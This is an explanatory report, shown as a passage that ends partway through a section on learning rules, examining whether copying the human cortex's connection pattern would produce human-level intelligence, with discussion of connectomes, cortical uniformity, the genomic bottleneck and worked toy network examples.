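# Would copying the wiring of the human cortex produce human-level intelligence?

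## What would be copied, and what would count as success

The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, has about six layers of cells. Much of human intelligence seems to come from the way evolution elaborated it, as Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). Some researchers and companies conclude from this that an artificial system whose units connect in the same pattern as the cells of the human cortex should reach human-level general intelligence. Critics reply that a pattern of connections does not determine how the connections change with experience, and that it leaves out whatever people do when they arrive at a new scientific idea. The two positions are hard to judge without first defining "wiring" and "human-level".

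### Neurons, synapses and maps

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells. It receives chemical signals on its branching arms, called dendrites. Enough excitation triggers a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The spike makes the far end of the axon release neurotransmitters, molecules that carry the signal across a junction, the synapse, to the next cell. Some neurons excite their targets and others inhibit them. Slower chemicals called neuromodulators spread more widely and change how whole populations of neurons behave over seconds to minutes. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) gives the usual figures for the human brain as 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

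Both figures are less certain than they look. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the first to a study of four men's brains and calculated that four brains narrow the male average only to between 73 and 99 billion. The one other count Goriely could find, of five elderly women, averaged 67 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the 86 billion figure, although Lent's own group had produced the lower count. The argument about copying does not depend on who is right.

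A perfect copy of the cortex would leave out roughly four in five of the brain's neurons. The cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the total, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, though three separate counts gave averages from 10 to 21 billion. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has only a tenth of the brain's mass but about 69 billion neurons. That figure is listed in BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, and comes from the four-brain study.

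The figure of 100 trillion synapses is probably low. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in the neocortex alone in five young men, and *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) puts the number at about 150 trillion. That is several thousand synapses per cortical neuron. Since 16 billion neurons form about 2.6 × 10²⁰ ordered pairs, 150 trillion synapses can link fewer than one pair in a million. A wiring diagram of the cortex would record which few thousand of the 16 billion neurons each cell is connected to.

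The arrangement has some regularity. Besides the layers, there are narrow vertical minicolumns, which *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* describes as strings of pyramidal cells (the main excitatory type) surrounded by inhibition. Some theories treat a cortical column, a small vertical group of neurons, as a unit of computation that the cortex repeats. If that is right, copying gets much easier, since one would need only the design of a column and the rules for joining columns. But counts have found that the density of neurons varies between species, between areas of the cortex and between layers, as the review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* recounts. Early researchers had assumed that a column had the same number of neurons in every mammal.

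A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system. Here the word means a map of connections between individual neurons unless regions are mentioned. To make one, researchers preserve dead tissue, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under an electron microscope and trace every cell from slice to slice, mostly with software whose errors people then correct. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress so far. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

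Mapping the wiring of even a whole mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, is a huge undertaking. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, better software has since cut the cost of proofreading to about that of the imaging. Still, nobody has a wiring diagram of the human cortex, so all the evidence on whether copying it would produce human-level intelligence is indirect.

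### What a copy could include

A copy of a brain could include very little detail or a great deal. The options below range from the coarsest wiring map to things well beyond what a microscope can show.

1. The graph of regions: which areas of the brain send fibres to which other areas.
2. The graph of neurons: which individual cells form synapses onto which.
3. Signed weights. A synaptic weight is the strength of one connection together with its sign, exciting or inhibiting.
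4. Cell properties, meaning how a given neuron turns its input into spikes. This depends on its shape and on its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane.
5. Chemical signals that do not follow the wiring from point to point, such as neuromodulators and hormones.
6. Learning rules, by which activity, error or reward changes a weight. Rules for growing and removing synapses belong here too.
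7. The rest of the brain and the body, including the cerebellum, the senses and the muscles.
8. An upbringing: years of experience, language, teaching and other people.

Only the first two items are topology, the pattern of which units connect to which, though people sometimes loosely call the later items "the wiring".

A formula makes the boundary exact. Simple network models compute the activity x of unit i at the next moment like this:

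xᵢ(t+1) = f( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + uᵢ(t) )

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if unit j connects to unit i and 0 otherwise, wᵢⱼ is the weight of that connection, uᵢ is input from outside, and f is how the unit responds. Topology is the table of ones and zeros. The weights and f are separate choices, and a learning rule is a further equation for how w changes over time. The network's dynamics, meaning how its activity unfolds, depend on all of these. If every weight were zero, for example, the units would pass no signals to each other, even if the topology had been copied perfectly.

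In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked a workshop of neuroscientists, computer scientists and others how detailed a brain emulation would have to be. They used a scale of eleven levels, running from abstract modules of thought (level 1) through the connections between regions (level 2) down to quantum interactions (level 11). The rough consensus was that an emulation would need levels 4 to 6. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons whose synapses have changing states, level 5 adds ion channels and voltages, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Two participants hoped that coarser models would be enough, while two others suspected that an emulation might need to include protein complexes, at least to begin with.

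Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard at least as high. Their "minimal brain emulation" has a complete and verified connectome, diverse cell types, neurons divided into compartments, several interacting systems of neuromodulators, and full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections. They also say that nobody knows which of the many possible ingredients are essential, and that only going back and forth between modelling and experiment can settle it.

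Someone who believes that copying the wiring's topology is enough could fairly answer that these are requirements for brain emulation. An emulation is a simulation meant to reproduce the computations of a particular brain, with parts that keep their biological meaning, and it has to behave like the original for the same internal reasons. A machine could be as capable as a person without behaving like any particular person, and it might need far less detail.

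Whether copying the wiring could be enough depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system can be copied at one level without copying the finer details beneath it. A computer has this separation, because one can copy its logic and ignore the exact electric currents. A turbulent fluid does not, because one cannot predict the large eddies without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom think the brain might have a separation at the level of the synapse, where a simple rule could stand in for the detailed chemistry. Anyone who thinks topology is enough is betting on a separation at a much higher level, where even the strengths of the synapses are details that can be filled in some other way.

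### One adult's brain, or the plan of the species

"Copying the human cortex" can describe two quite different projects, and people often slide from one to the other.

One project is an adult copy. It takes a particular grown person and reproduces the connections in that person's brain. If it worked in full, the result would be what Sandberg and Bostrom call an individual brain emulation, which retains most of the memories and skills of the original. Copy someone who speaks French and the copy speaks French. (The simulated fruit fly that made news as an "upload" in 2026 belongs to this family.)

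The other project copies the species plan, meaning whatever healthy human brains have in common, including the layers, which cell types usually connect to each other, and the main routes between regions. Sandberg and Bostrom's matching criterion is a species-generic emulation, with the full range of human behaviour and human capacity to learn. Such a system would have to be taught French before it knew any.

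The distinction has a basis in biology. Experience changes the strength of synapses, and the set of synapses changes greatly during childhood. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* reports that density peaks at the age of one or two, about 50% above the adult average, and then declines until about sixteen. The wiring diagram of a person's frontal cortex therefore changes as they grow up, so a proposal to copy it has to specify which age to copy. These counts don't show that learning determines which synapses disappear, since some of the pruning could follow a built-in timetable.

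Zador describes innate structure as scaffolding and what an animal learns as content. Young rats have place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is at a particular spot, and these form a map the first time the pups explore an open space outside the nest. The tendency to make such maps is innate, but the rat has to learn the map of any given room. Similarly, monkeys raised without ever seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them, but still have to learn which face belongs to whom. Zador argues that the genome is far too small to list every connection, so parents must pass on a compact set of rules for wiring. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes the same arrangement as two nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop and an individual's learning as the inner one. The outer loop produces the species plan, and the two loops together produce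 an adult brain.

The two projects therefore need different things from the list above. An adult copy made from topology alone would lose the weights, and with them an unknown share of what the person had learned. A species plan does not need any individual's weights, but it is useless without a learning rule and an upbringing. Topology could give it an inductive bias, a built-in feature of a learner that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. That would be valuable, but it falls well short of intelligence. Success with one project would be weak evidence about the other, since a simulated animal could walk because its circuits were copied from an adult and still be unable to learn.

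### Architecture, objective and learning rule

The designer of an artificial neural network usually chooses an architecture (how the units are arranged and what routes information can take), an objective (the quantity that learning tends to improve) and a learning rule (how each weight changes). Training then sets the individual weights. In *A Deep Learning Framework for Neuroscience* (2019), Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed that neuroscientists study brains in the same way, arguing that a brain might be easier to understand through these three components than through a catalogue of what each neuron responds to.

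A network that names the animals in photographs might have a convolutional architecture, in which early layers detect edges in small patches of the picture and later layers combine them into larger shapes. Engineers took that idea, in simplified form, from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex of cats, as Quanta Magazine recounts. The network's objective is to get the names right. Its learning rule is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces error. Engineers calculate those adjustments in a network with many layers using a procedure called backpropagation, so this famous use of cortical wiring also relied on a learning method that did not come directly from neuroscience.

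Changing one component changes the outcome. For example, the same network will learn something different from the same pictures if it has to predict the next frame of a film, and it will learn nothing if its weights never change.

Topology is part of the brain's architecture, which is one of three components, along with its objectives and learning rules. Evolution presumably shaped all three, so the claim that copying the species plan would produce human-level intelligence is much safer if the plan includes all of them than if it means the layout alone. Unfortunately, a microscope can photograph the layout but not the objectives or learning rules.

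### The two claims

The sufficiency claim is that copying cortical topology is enough for human-level general intelligence. Taken literally, it is false, because a network with all its weights at zero does nothing. The version worth testing lets the builder supply the missing parts by ordinary engineering, with simple units, a standard learning rule such as gradient descent, a sensible objective and plenty of data. A convincing test must also try the same engineering with quite different wiring, because if that does just as well, the cortical topology was not responsible for the result.

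The necessity claim is that human-level general intelligence requires cortical topology. A single machine that reached that level with a different design would refute it. The transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, is a serious candidate. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes transformers as surprisingly powerful and strikingly unlike brains, with no internal dynamics and no ability to tell time.

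Cortical topology might be sufficient for human-level intelligence without being necessary, because other designs could also work. Or it might be necessary but produce intelligence only when combined with the right learning rule. The success of transformers is an argument against necessity, but not against sufficiency.

Both claims need a criterion for success. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total, and its scoring relies on the kinds of tests psychologists use on people. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with storing new long-term memories a particular weakness. Stronger models have since replaced both, but the definition is still useful because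 it is broad and testable.

In this report, human-level general intelligence also includes the ability to do new science, because a system could do very well on tests written for educated adults by mastering what people already know. The system must be able to find a question that nobody has answered, come up with an explanation that was not in its training material, work out what would count against that explanation, and change course when the results contradict it. The standard is a competent working scientist with the usual training and tools. The system does not need to be conscious, have a personality, or be the same person as someone whose brain was the model.

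No experiment available today tests either claim outright, but several kinds of evidence each bear on part of the question. Theory can establish whether networks with identical topology may compute different things, which bears only on sufficiency. Simulations of the worm and the fly, whose wiring researchers have mapped, show how much behaviour a copy of an adult brain produces, though neither animal does science. Experiments that alter the wiring and hold everything else fixed give the cleanest measure of what topology itself contributes, usually on small tasks. Large simulations of mammalian cortex can show whether size and realistic anatomy produce intelligent behaviour. Comparisons among natural brains bear on both claims, since a clever animal with a differently built brain is evidence against necessity, and mammals that share the basic cortical layout but do no science are evidence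 against sufficiency. AI systems built on cortical designs come closest to testing the species plan, provided that someone compares them with ordinary networks given the same data and computing power. The history and psychology of discovery can show how much of a scientist's achievement depends on things outside any one cortex, such as instruments, colleagues and centuries of written results.

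## The argument that a copied cortex should be intelligent

The case for copying the cortex has four steps:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and it has general intelligence.
2. The cortex has a similar circuit throughout, so one kind of circuit may serve vision, language and reasoning.
3. The genome is small, so the plan for building a cortex must be short.
4. Therefore an artificial system with the same plan should have the same abilities.

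The first step of the argument is hard to dispute. People do science, and nobody has found anything in their heads except physical matter, so some arrangement of matter can do science. But this doesn't show which features of the arrangement are responsible. Everyone who has done science also had a body, and other people spent many years feeding, talking to and teaching them.

The claims about the circuit and the genome are more controversial, but they are also more informative because together they suggest that the thing to copy is simple.

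### One circuit for everything

In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded from single cells in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Cells in the same vertical column, through all the layers, responded to similar stimuli. Physiologists then found the same pattern in many other areas, as *The life of the cortical column* recounts, and Mountcastle came to describe the column as an "elementary unit of organization" for the entire cortex. If that is right, seeing and talking differ mostly in the signals that their patches of cortex receive.

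Jeff Hawkins brought this idea to a wide audience in *On Intelligence* (2004), citing an experiment in which researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing areas of ferrets. Hawkins later backed Monty, an AI system with column-like modules. Ray Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* (2012) proposes that the neocortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers in a hierarchy. When someone reads, low-level recognisers respond to the strokes of letters, higher ones to whole letters, and still higher ones to words. Signals also travel downwards, so a reader who sees "ele_hant" already expects a "p". Kurzweil thinks nearly all thought works this way.

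Kurzweil, however, planned to build the hierarchy from hidden Markov models rather than by copying the brain's connections. Hidden Markov models are statistical models that infer a hidden sequence of states from visible evidence. The hierarchy would be tuned with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary the best candidates and keep the improvements. Kurzweil also planned to add a separate module to look for contradictions among the system's ideas, which seems unnecessary if a uniform hierarchy of pattern recognisers can already do everything.

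Anatomists call a more detailed version of the hypothesis the canonical microcircuit. According to *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* (2021), researchers first drew the diagram from scattered samples of neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, and left out inhibitory cells. The main features of a later version, which included them, were that excitation and inhibition always come together and that cortical neurons get more of their excitation from each other than from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. According to the same review, the many similarities between cortical areas strongly support the hypothesis, though the areas also differ. Zador likewise describes the wiring of visual and auditory cortex as quite similar, and suggests that one circuit with minor variations may serve most of what mammals do.

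The idea of the column itself has held up less well. In 2005, the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of work on it and reported "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". One difficulty, as *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) explains, is that the responses of cells change abruptly about every 500 micrometres, but stained slices of cortex show no boundaries at those places. *Whose cortical column would that be?* (2010) says that no one has "seen" the anatomy of a column. Mountcastle's solution was the much narrower minicolumn, whose cells supposedly connect more strongly up and down than sideways. Better methods later showed that 90% of synapses reach neurons more than 100 micrometres outside the minicolumn, which undermined that idea too.

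Some animals also manage without certain columns. In many species, inputs from the left and right eyes form alternating bands in the visual cortex, called ocular dominance columns. Tree shrews have none, according to *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system*, and in squirrel monkeys the columns vary a great deal, even within one animal. Vision therefore seems unlikely to depend on them.

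This is a problem for any plan to copy one column and repeat it a few hundred thousand times. But the cortex could still be uniform, because it could follow the same rules of connection everywhere without being divided into discrete units.

Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, challenged the idea that the cortex is uniform. They noted that nearly four decades after researchers proposed a canonical circuit, there was still no consensus that it existed. They proposed instead that the cortex has a diverse set of building blocks, each suited to a different elementary operation. A related talk, *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, describes an array of blocks that the brain can reconfigure, and argues that there is little evidence that a uniform system can handle abstract, symbolic tasks such as language. Marcus and colleagues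 also listed ten computations that they thought were fundamentally different, including working memory and variable binding, which means tying a placeholder, such as the subject of a sentence, to a particular word.

Byrnes (2020) responded to the challenge in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, going through all ten tasks. Byrnes proposed a single algorithm that builds small predictive models and combines them, so that a model of "purple" and a model of "jar" can join into a model of "purple jar". Variable binding would work the same way, with models of particular words predicting models of "noun" and "verb". Working memory might just be models fading gradually when they go out of use. Byrnes has since added a warning that the post contains mistakes. Even taken at face value, the post shows only that one algorithm could conceivably cover the list, because Byrnes did not build the algorithm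 and test it on the ten tasks.

### What recent maps of cell types add

Evidence on whether different areas of the human cortex have the same ingredients has become much better since 2025. In *Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality*, Palmer, Song and colleagues (2026) measured gene activity in cells from six donors. The cells came from nine areas of the cortex, including those for vision, hearing, touch and movement, as well as parts of the frontal lobe. They profiled over three million cell nuclei, of which about 1.7 million passed quality checks, and sorted the cells into 24 subclasses and 120 finer types.

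The result mostly favours uniformity. The genes that distinguish one subclass from another followed the same pattern in every area, and the proportions of the subclasses usually varied only slightly. Visual cortex was the exception, with a markedly higher ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons and some distinctive excitatory cells. In mice, *Selective collateralization of transcriptomically distinct neurons organizes visual-stream output* (2026) found all the major excitatory subclasses in the visual cortex, but extra ones in the retrosplenial and entorhinal cortex, two regions involved in memory and navigation.

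However, Palmer and colleagues found that neurons of the same subclass differ chemically from one area to another. The machinery that regulates calcium in the cell varies from the front of the brain to the back. Several families of receptors, the molecules that detect neurotransmitters, differ in some of their parts between sensory areas and the areas that combine information from many senses. Palmer and colleagues expect both differences to affect how neurons signal and how their connections change. Two patches of cortex with identical topology could therefore learn differently.

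Some of this variation appears long before a child could have learned anything. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (2025) mapped more than 18 million cells in the cortex of human fetuses. Most areas blended gradually into their neighbours, but by the twentieth week of pregnancy there was a sharp boundary between the primary visual cortex, which receives signals from the eyes through the thalamus, and the secondary visual cortex next to it.

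Even the six layers are less uniform than in textbook drawings. *In vivo cartography of state-dependent signal flow hierarchy* (2025) uses a classification of human cortex that ranges from areas with six distinct layers to areas with no clear layers. Similar layers may also contain different arrangements of cell types in different species. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences in cortical cell type organization* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2026) found such differences between the visual cortex of opossums and that of mice.

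Byrnes would call many of these differences hyperparameters, which in machine learning are settings the designer chooses before training, such as how fast the weights change. On this view, the whole cortex runs the same algorithm with different settings. Marcus and colleagues would presumably say that the regions have different building blocks. Maps of gene activity cannot settle this disagreement, because they show which cells are present and which genes are active, but not which cells connect or what they compute. At most, the new maps show that the human cortex has a largely common set of parts, with regional adjustments that may or may not be important.

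### What fits in 750 megabytes

The argument from the genome is easier to check, because it is mostly arithmetic. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each position holds one of four possible bases, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 750 megabytes

Now suppose that the genome had to list every synapse in the brain. There are about 86 billion neurons, so naming the target of one synapse takes log₂(86 × 10⁹), or about 36 bits. For 100 trillion synapses, that comes to:

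10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 450 terabytes

The list is about 600,000 times too long for the genome. Zador, using slightly rounder numbers, describes the genome as at least six orders of magnitude too small, while *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* gives five to six orders for the cortex. Refining these estimates would not close the gap. Ignoring the order in which the list names each neuron's targets would save about a quarter of the space, but higher estimates of the number of synapses would add back more than that. The genome's 750 megabytes is also a generous upper limit, because the same DNA has to build the rest of the body. Kurzweil estimates that the whole genome compresses to between 30 and 100 megabytes.

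A very small animal's genome has room to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which ones connect to which has 302 × 302 entries and takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits. The human genome is only about thirty times longer than the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

Zador therefore concludes that parents pass on rules for wiring. Such rules can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to lay out a grid of any size. Under a somewhat richer rule, cells could connect only to partners with certain molecules on their surface. *Constructive connectomics* (2022) describes how growth itself might guide axons over longer distances. As cells divide, their descendants inherit related patterns of gene activity, which creates chemical gradients across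 the growing brain that axons can follow.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* points out that rules as simple as the grid don't usually produce networks that can do anything complicated. Its experiments tested whether a compact rule could transmit a skill. The researchers trained an artificial network with about 636,000 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller network, with about 2,000, to act as its genome. Given the labels of any two units in the large network, the small one output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers then set the large network's connection strengths from these outputs, trained it a little more, updated the small network to match, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

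By the end, the small network could generate a large one that got 94% of digits right before any training of its own. Random guessing would get 10%, and a fully trained network got about 98%. On the video game BeamRider, a generated network played almost perfectly from the start, even when its "genome" was about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

That makes it much easier to believe that a short plan could produce a capable brain. It falls well short of proof, since 3,500 is a long way from 600,000. However, the researchers calculate that the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so bigger networks might compress much further. They also used gradient descent, whereas nature has only mutation and selection. Perhaps a greater concern for general intelligence is that the compact rules sometimes transmitted only a particular skill. A network that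 had inherited its weights for digits learned to recognise clothes more slowly than one that started from random weights. With a larger network and more varied pictures, the inherited early layers sped up learning on a new task, while the last layers slowed it down.

### Growth and shortcuts

Some AI researchers instead conclude from the genome's small size that nearly everything in the adult brain must come from learning, so engineers can ignore how brains grow. Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, rejects this in TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021). He argues that a gigabyte of genetic information can produce far more information through growth.

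The article's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three simple rules about their neighbours. A small starting pattern can develop into very complicated behaviour. Another such system, Rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can. No general formula gives the state of systems like these after a million steps, and the only sure way to find it is to run every step.

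Hiesinger thinks brains develop in much the same way. Cells activate some of their genes, the products of those genes affect which genes the cells activate next, and a step that is possible at one stage may never be possible again. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, he concludes that the process needs time and energy and has no shortcuts.

*Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity”* cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work on complexity, according to which nothing can be more complex than the program and data that produced it. If the genome is about a gigabyte, then the brain's wiring must be vastly simpler than a list of its synapses makes it look. This and Hiesinger's argument can both be right, because Chaitin's limit applies to the length of the shortest description, whereas Hiesinger is concerned with the work of getting from the description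 to the result, and a short program can take a very long time to run. The limit also covers only what comes from the genome, and an adult brain contains plenty of information from experience and chance.

Hiesinger's argument has little force against copying an adult's wiring, because growth has already finished and the microscope records the result. It is a serious obstacle to reading the species plan out of DNA. A middle route is to measure how the various cell types connect in many finished brains, then generate a new network with the same statistics. This skips growth but loses whatever the statistics fail to capture. Hiesinger has not shown that the lost part is essential, and acknowledged in 2021 that nobody had yet demonstrated a grown artificial network doing something that deep learning could not.

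Hiesinger also objects to the goal of "human-level intelligence", finding the phrase slightly nonsensical because human intelligence is a particular kind of intelligence, not a level on a scale. Making a machine truly human would require getting the right kind of information into it, and the only known way to do that is the biological one. Someone who wants a machine that can do science, and doesn't mind if it's otherwise quite unlike a person, can accept all of this and still try to build one.

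Zador's 2019 essay ends with a similar argument. An aeroplane is faster than a bird and can carry more, but it can't dive into the water to catch a fish. Zador argues that what people call general intelligence is a narrow set of human abilities, and that only a machine with a structure similar to a brain's will match them. This version of the necessity claim has held up less well than the rest of the essay. In 2024 Zador told Middlebrooks, in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that transformers are so unlike brains that they are "almost a counter-example" to the successes of brain-inspired AI.

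### Copying the algorithm

The writers Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes both believe strongly in cortical uniformity, but their conclusion differs from the sufficiency claim. They think the thing worth copying is how the cortex learns.

Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) contrasts two theories. In the first, evolved modularity, the mind is a collection of specialised programs that evolved for jobs such as recognising faces and choosing mates. In the second, which Cannell prefers, people learn all of their significant mental skills, so the genome has to provide only the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture, and a small library of simple circuits. Cannell thinks that the genome specifies connections between whole modules, each of which grows by repeating a simple pattern. The initial design of the primary visual cortex, which has about 200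 million neurons by Cannell's figures, therefore need be no more complicated than that of a much smaller module.

Cannell's learning machine also includes much more than a cortex. In Cannell's account, the neocortex is like a set of general-purpose processors, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as a central controller that learns how to route information between them. Other structures store recent memories and supply an initial sense of what is rewarding. Copying only the cortex would leave out the controller that coordinates its work. Much of this is speculative, as Cannell says of some parts, and the support from deep learning's successes is indirect. Those successes show that general learning methods are powerful, but not that the brain uses one.

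Byrnes agrees that the cortex is roughly uniform and, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, argues for copying its algorithms. Byrnes argues that a useful computation in the brain must be useful for some intelligible reason, even though evolution may have implemented it in a bizarre way. For example, decades of research have not fully explained how a cluster of about thirty neurons in crustaceans produces a rhythm, yet a programmer can produce a rhythm with a single line of code. Byrnes expects the same to be true of the cortex, which learns patterns, predicts what will happen and chooses actions that bring reward. Other supporters of this view add that people went from living on the savannah to doing modern science without any change in the brain's design.

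The example has an obvious weakness. A rhythm is a familiar thing, but nobody can yet write down the function that the cortex computes, let alone replace it with a line of code. Byrnes admits that his confidence here is largely a gut feeling, and that many people who know more neuroscience disagree.

In 2020 Byrnes thought that the coarse diagram of which cortical regions connect to which did not contribute much to human intelligence. Byrnes accepts that the genome probably fixes this diagram and that human intelligence requires suitable connections between regions. It also requires signals from outside the cortex, for instance to mark human speech as worth attending to. Byrnes did not know whether a brain could work at all if it started with a random diagram. If Byrnes is right about how little the diagram contributes, a builder with the learning algorithm and a mediocre diagram would be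 far better off than one with a perfect diagram and no algorithm.

### From the whole plan to topology alone

Suppose that every claim in the argument is true. The brain is a physical system, its cortex repeats one circuit, and its plan is short. What follows is that engineers could build an intelligent system by carrying out the whole plan, including the parts outside the cortex, and then giving it an upbringing. Topology is only one part of that plan, so to conclude that the topology of the cortex is enough, one needs a further premise:

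5. Everything else in the plan is either unimportant for general intelligence or something that engineers can replace with standard parts.

This argument gets some support from Zador's observation that most of the information in a full description of a large, sparse network specifies where the connections are, rather than how strong they are. If naming a connection's target takes 36 bits and recording its strength takes 4, topology makes up 90% of the description. One might reasonably hope that copying that 90% would give most of the benefit of copying everything.

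But the number of bits measures how long a description is, not how much each part matters. Recording whether a synapse excites or inhibits takes only one bit, but getting it wrong reverses the connection's effect. In the experiment with handwritten digits, shuffling the weights of the network that scored 94% at the start reduced its score to 10%, the same as guessing. Every unit in one layer of that network connects to every unit in the next, so the shuffle didn't change the topology. In this case, the compact rule had given the network its initial skill entirely through the arrangement of connection strengths. The shuffled network still learned faster than an ordinary untrained one, so the overall mix of strengths had some value by itself.

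Zador would probably not be surprised if copying topology alone failed to produce human-level intelligence. The 2019 essay defines "wiring" to include the strengths of connections, and *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* defines "connectivity" the same way, so citing them in support of copying topology alone changes what those words mean. Cannell's view gives even less support to the claim that copying the wiring is enough. Cannell thinks most of the genetic information for the brain has to specify the machinery of neurons, synapses and neurotransmitters, while repetition generates the large-scale wiring from little genetic information. The regional differences in receptors and calcium that Palmer and colleagues found are differences in that machinery.

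Engineers might still be able to replace the missing machinery with standard parts such as gradient descent. Cannell reports that many learning algorithms can reproduce the features and connectivity of real cortex when trained on suitable sensory data. If so, the brain's own learning rule may not be essential. But the same finding makes copying the topology look less essential too, because a network could learn cortical connectivity from data instead.

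## What a wiring diagram leaves undetermined

Whether standard parts can replace the machinery that a wiring diagram omits depends partly on how much it omits. Even in a network of two units, topology can leave the most important things undetermined.

### Two units in a loop

Suppose that unit 1 and unit 2 each connect to the other. Call their activity x₁ and x₂, the weight of the connection into unit 1 a, and the weight of the connection into unit 2 b. A simple model of how the activity changes over time is dx/dt = −x + Wx, where W is the table of weights. Written out, there is one equation for each unit:

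dx₁/dt = −x₁ + a·x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + b·x₁

The minus signs mean that a unit's activity leaks away if it gets no input. The other terms are the input from its partner.

To see what the pair will do, look for patterns of activity that keep their shape while growing or shrinking at a constant rate, λ. If x₁ and x₂ are both proportional to e^(λt), the equations give (λ + 1)² = ab, so there are two possible rates:

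λ = −1 ± √(ab)

Mathematicians call these rates the system's eigenvalues. A pattern with a negative rate fades, and one with a positive rate grows. If ab is negative, its square root is imaginary, so the activity oscillates.

| a | b | ab | Rates | What the activity does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 and −1.5 | Dies away |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 and −3 | Grows |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | −1 ± 2i | Oscillates as it fades |

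If both units start with an activity of 1, weights of 0.5 make the activity halve about every 1.4 units of time, while weights of 2 make it double about every 0.7. In a real brain the growth would level off, because cells have a maximum firing rate. With weights of 2 and −2, the activity swings back and forth and shrinks by about 96% each cycle.

All three networks have the same topology. A map that also recorded signs would distinguish the oscillating one, since one of its connections is inhibitory. It wouldn't distinguish the other two, so it wouldn't show whether a signal would vanish or come to dominate the network. If both weights are −2, the rates are again 1 and −3, but in the growing pattern one unit now rises while the other falls. A small difference between them therefore gets bigger, which makes the network a crude switch.

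Topology does rule out some behavior. If one of the two connections is missing, ab is zero and both rates are −1, so the activity eventually dies away whatever the weight of the other connection. When both connections are present, activity can sustain itself, but whether it does depends on their weights.

Someone who plans to copy the topology and then train the network can accept all this, because training would set the weights, but they would still have to decide how to train it.

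### One synapse, several learning rules

Consider a single synapse with a weight w of 0.5. Its input x is 1, and the output y is the input times the weight, or 0.5. The learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, is 0.1. Here is how four well-known rules would change the weight:

| Learning rule | Formula for the change | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | η·x·y | +0.05 |
| Hebbian, gated by a reward signal r = −1 | η·r·x·y | −0.05 |
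| Error-correcting, with a target of 1 | η·(target − y)·x | +0.05 |
| Oja's rule | η·y·(x − y·w) | +0.0375 |

A Hebbian rule strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides of it are active together. The reward-gated version multiplies that change by a signal of how good the result was, so the same activity weakens the synapse after a bad result. The error-correcting rule moves the output towards a target, and is equivalent to gradient descent in a network this simple. Oja's rule is the Hebbian rule plus a term that keeps the synapse from strengthening without limit.

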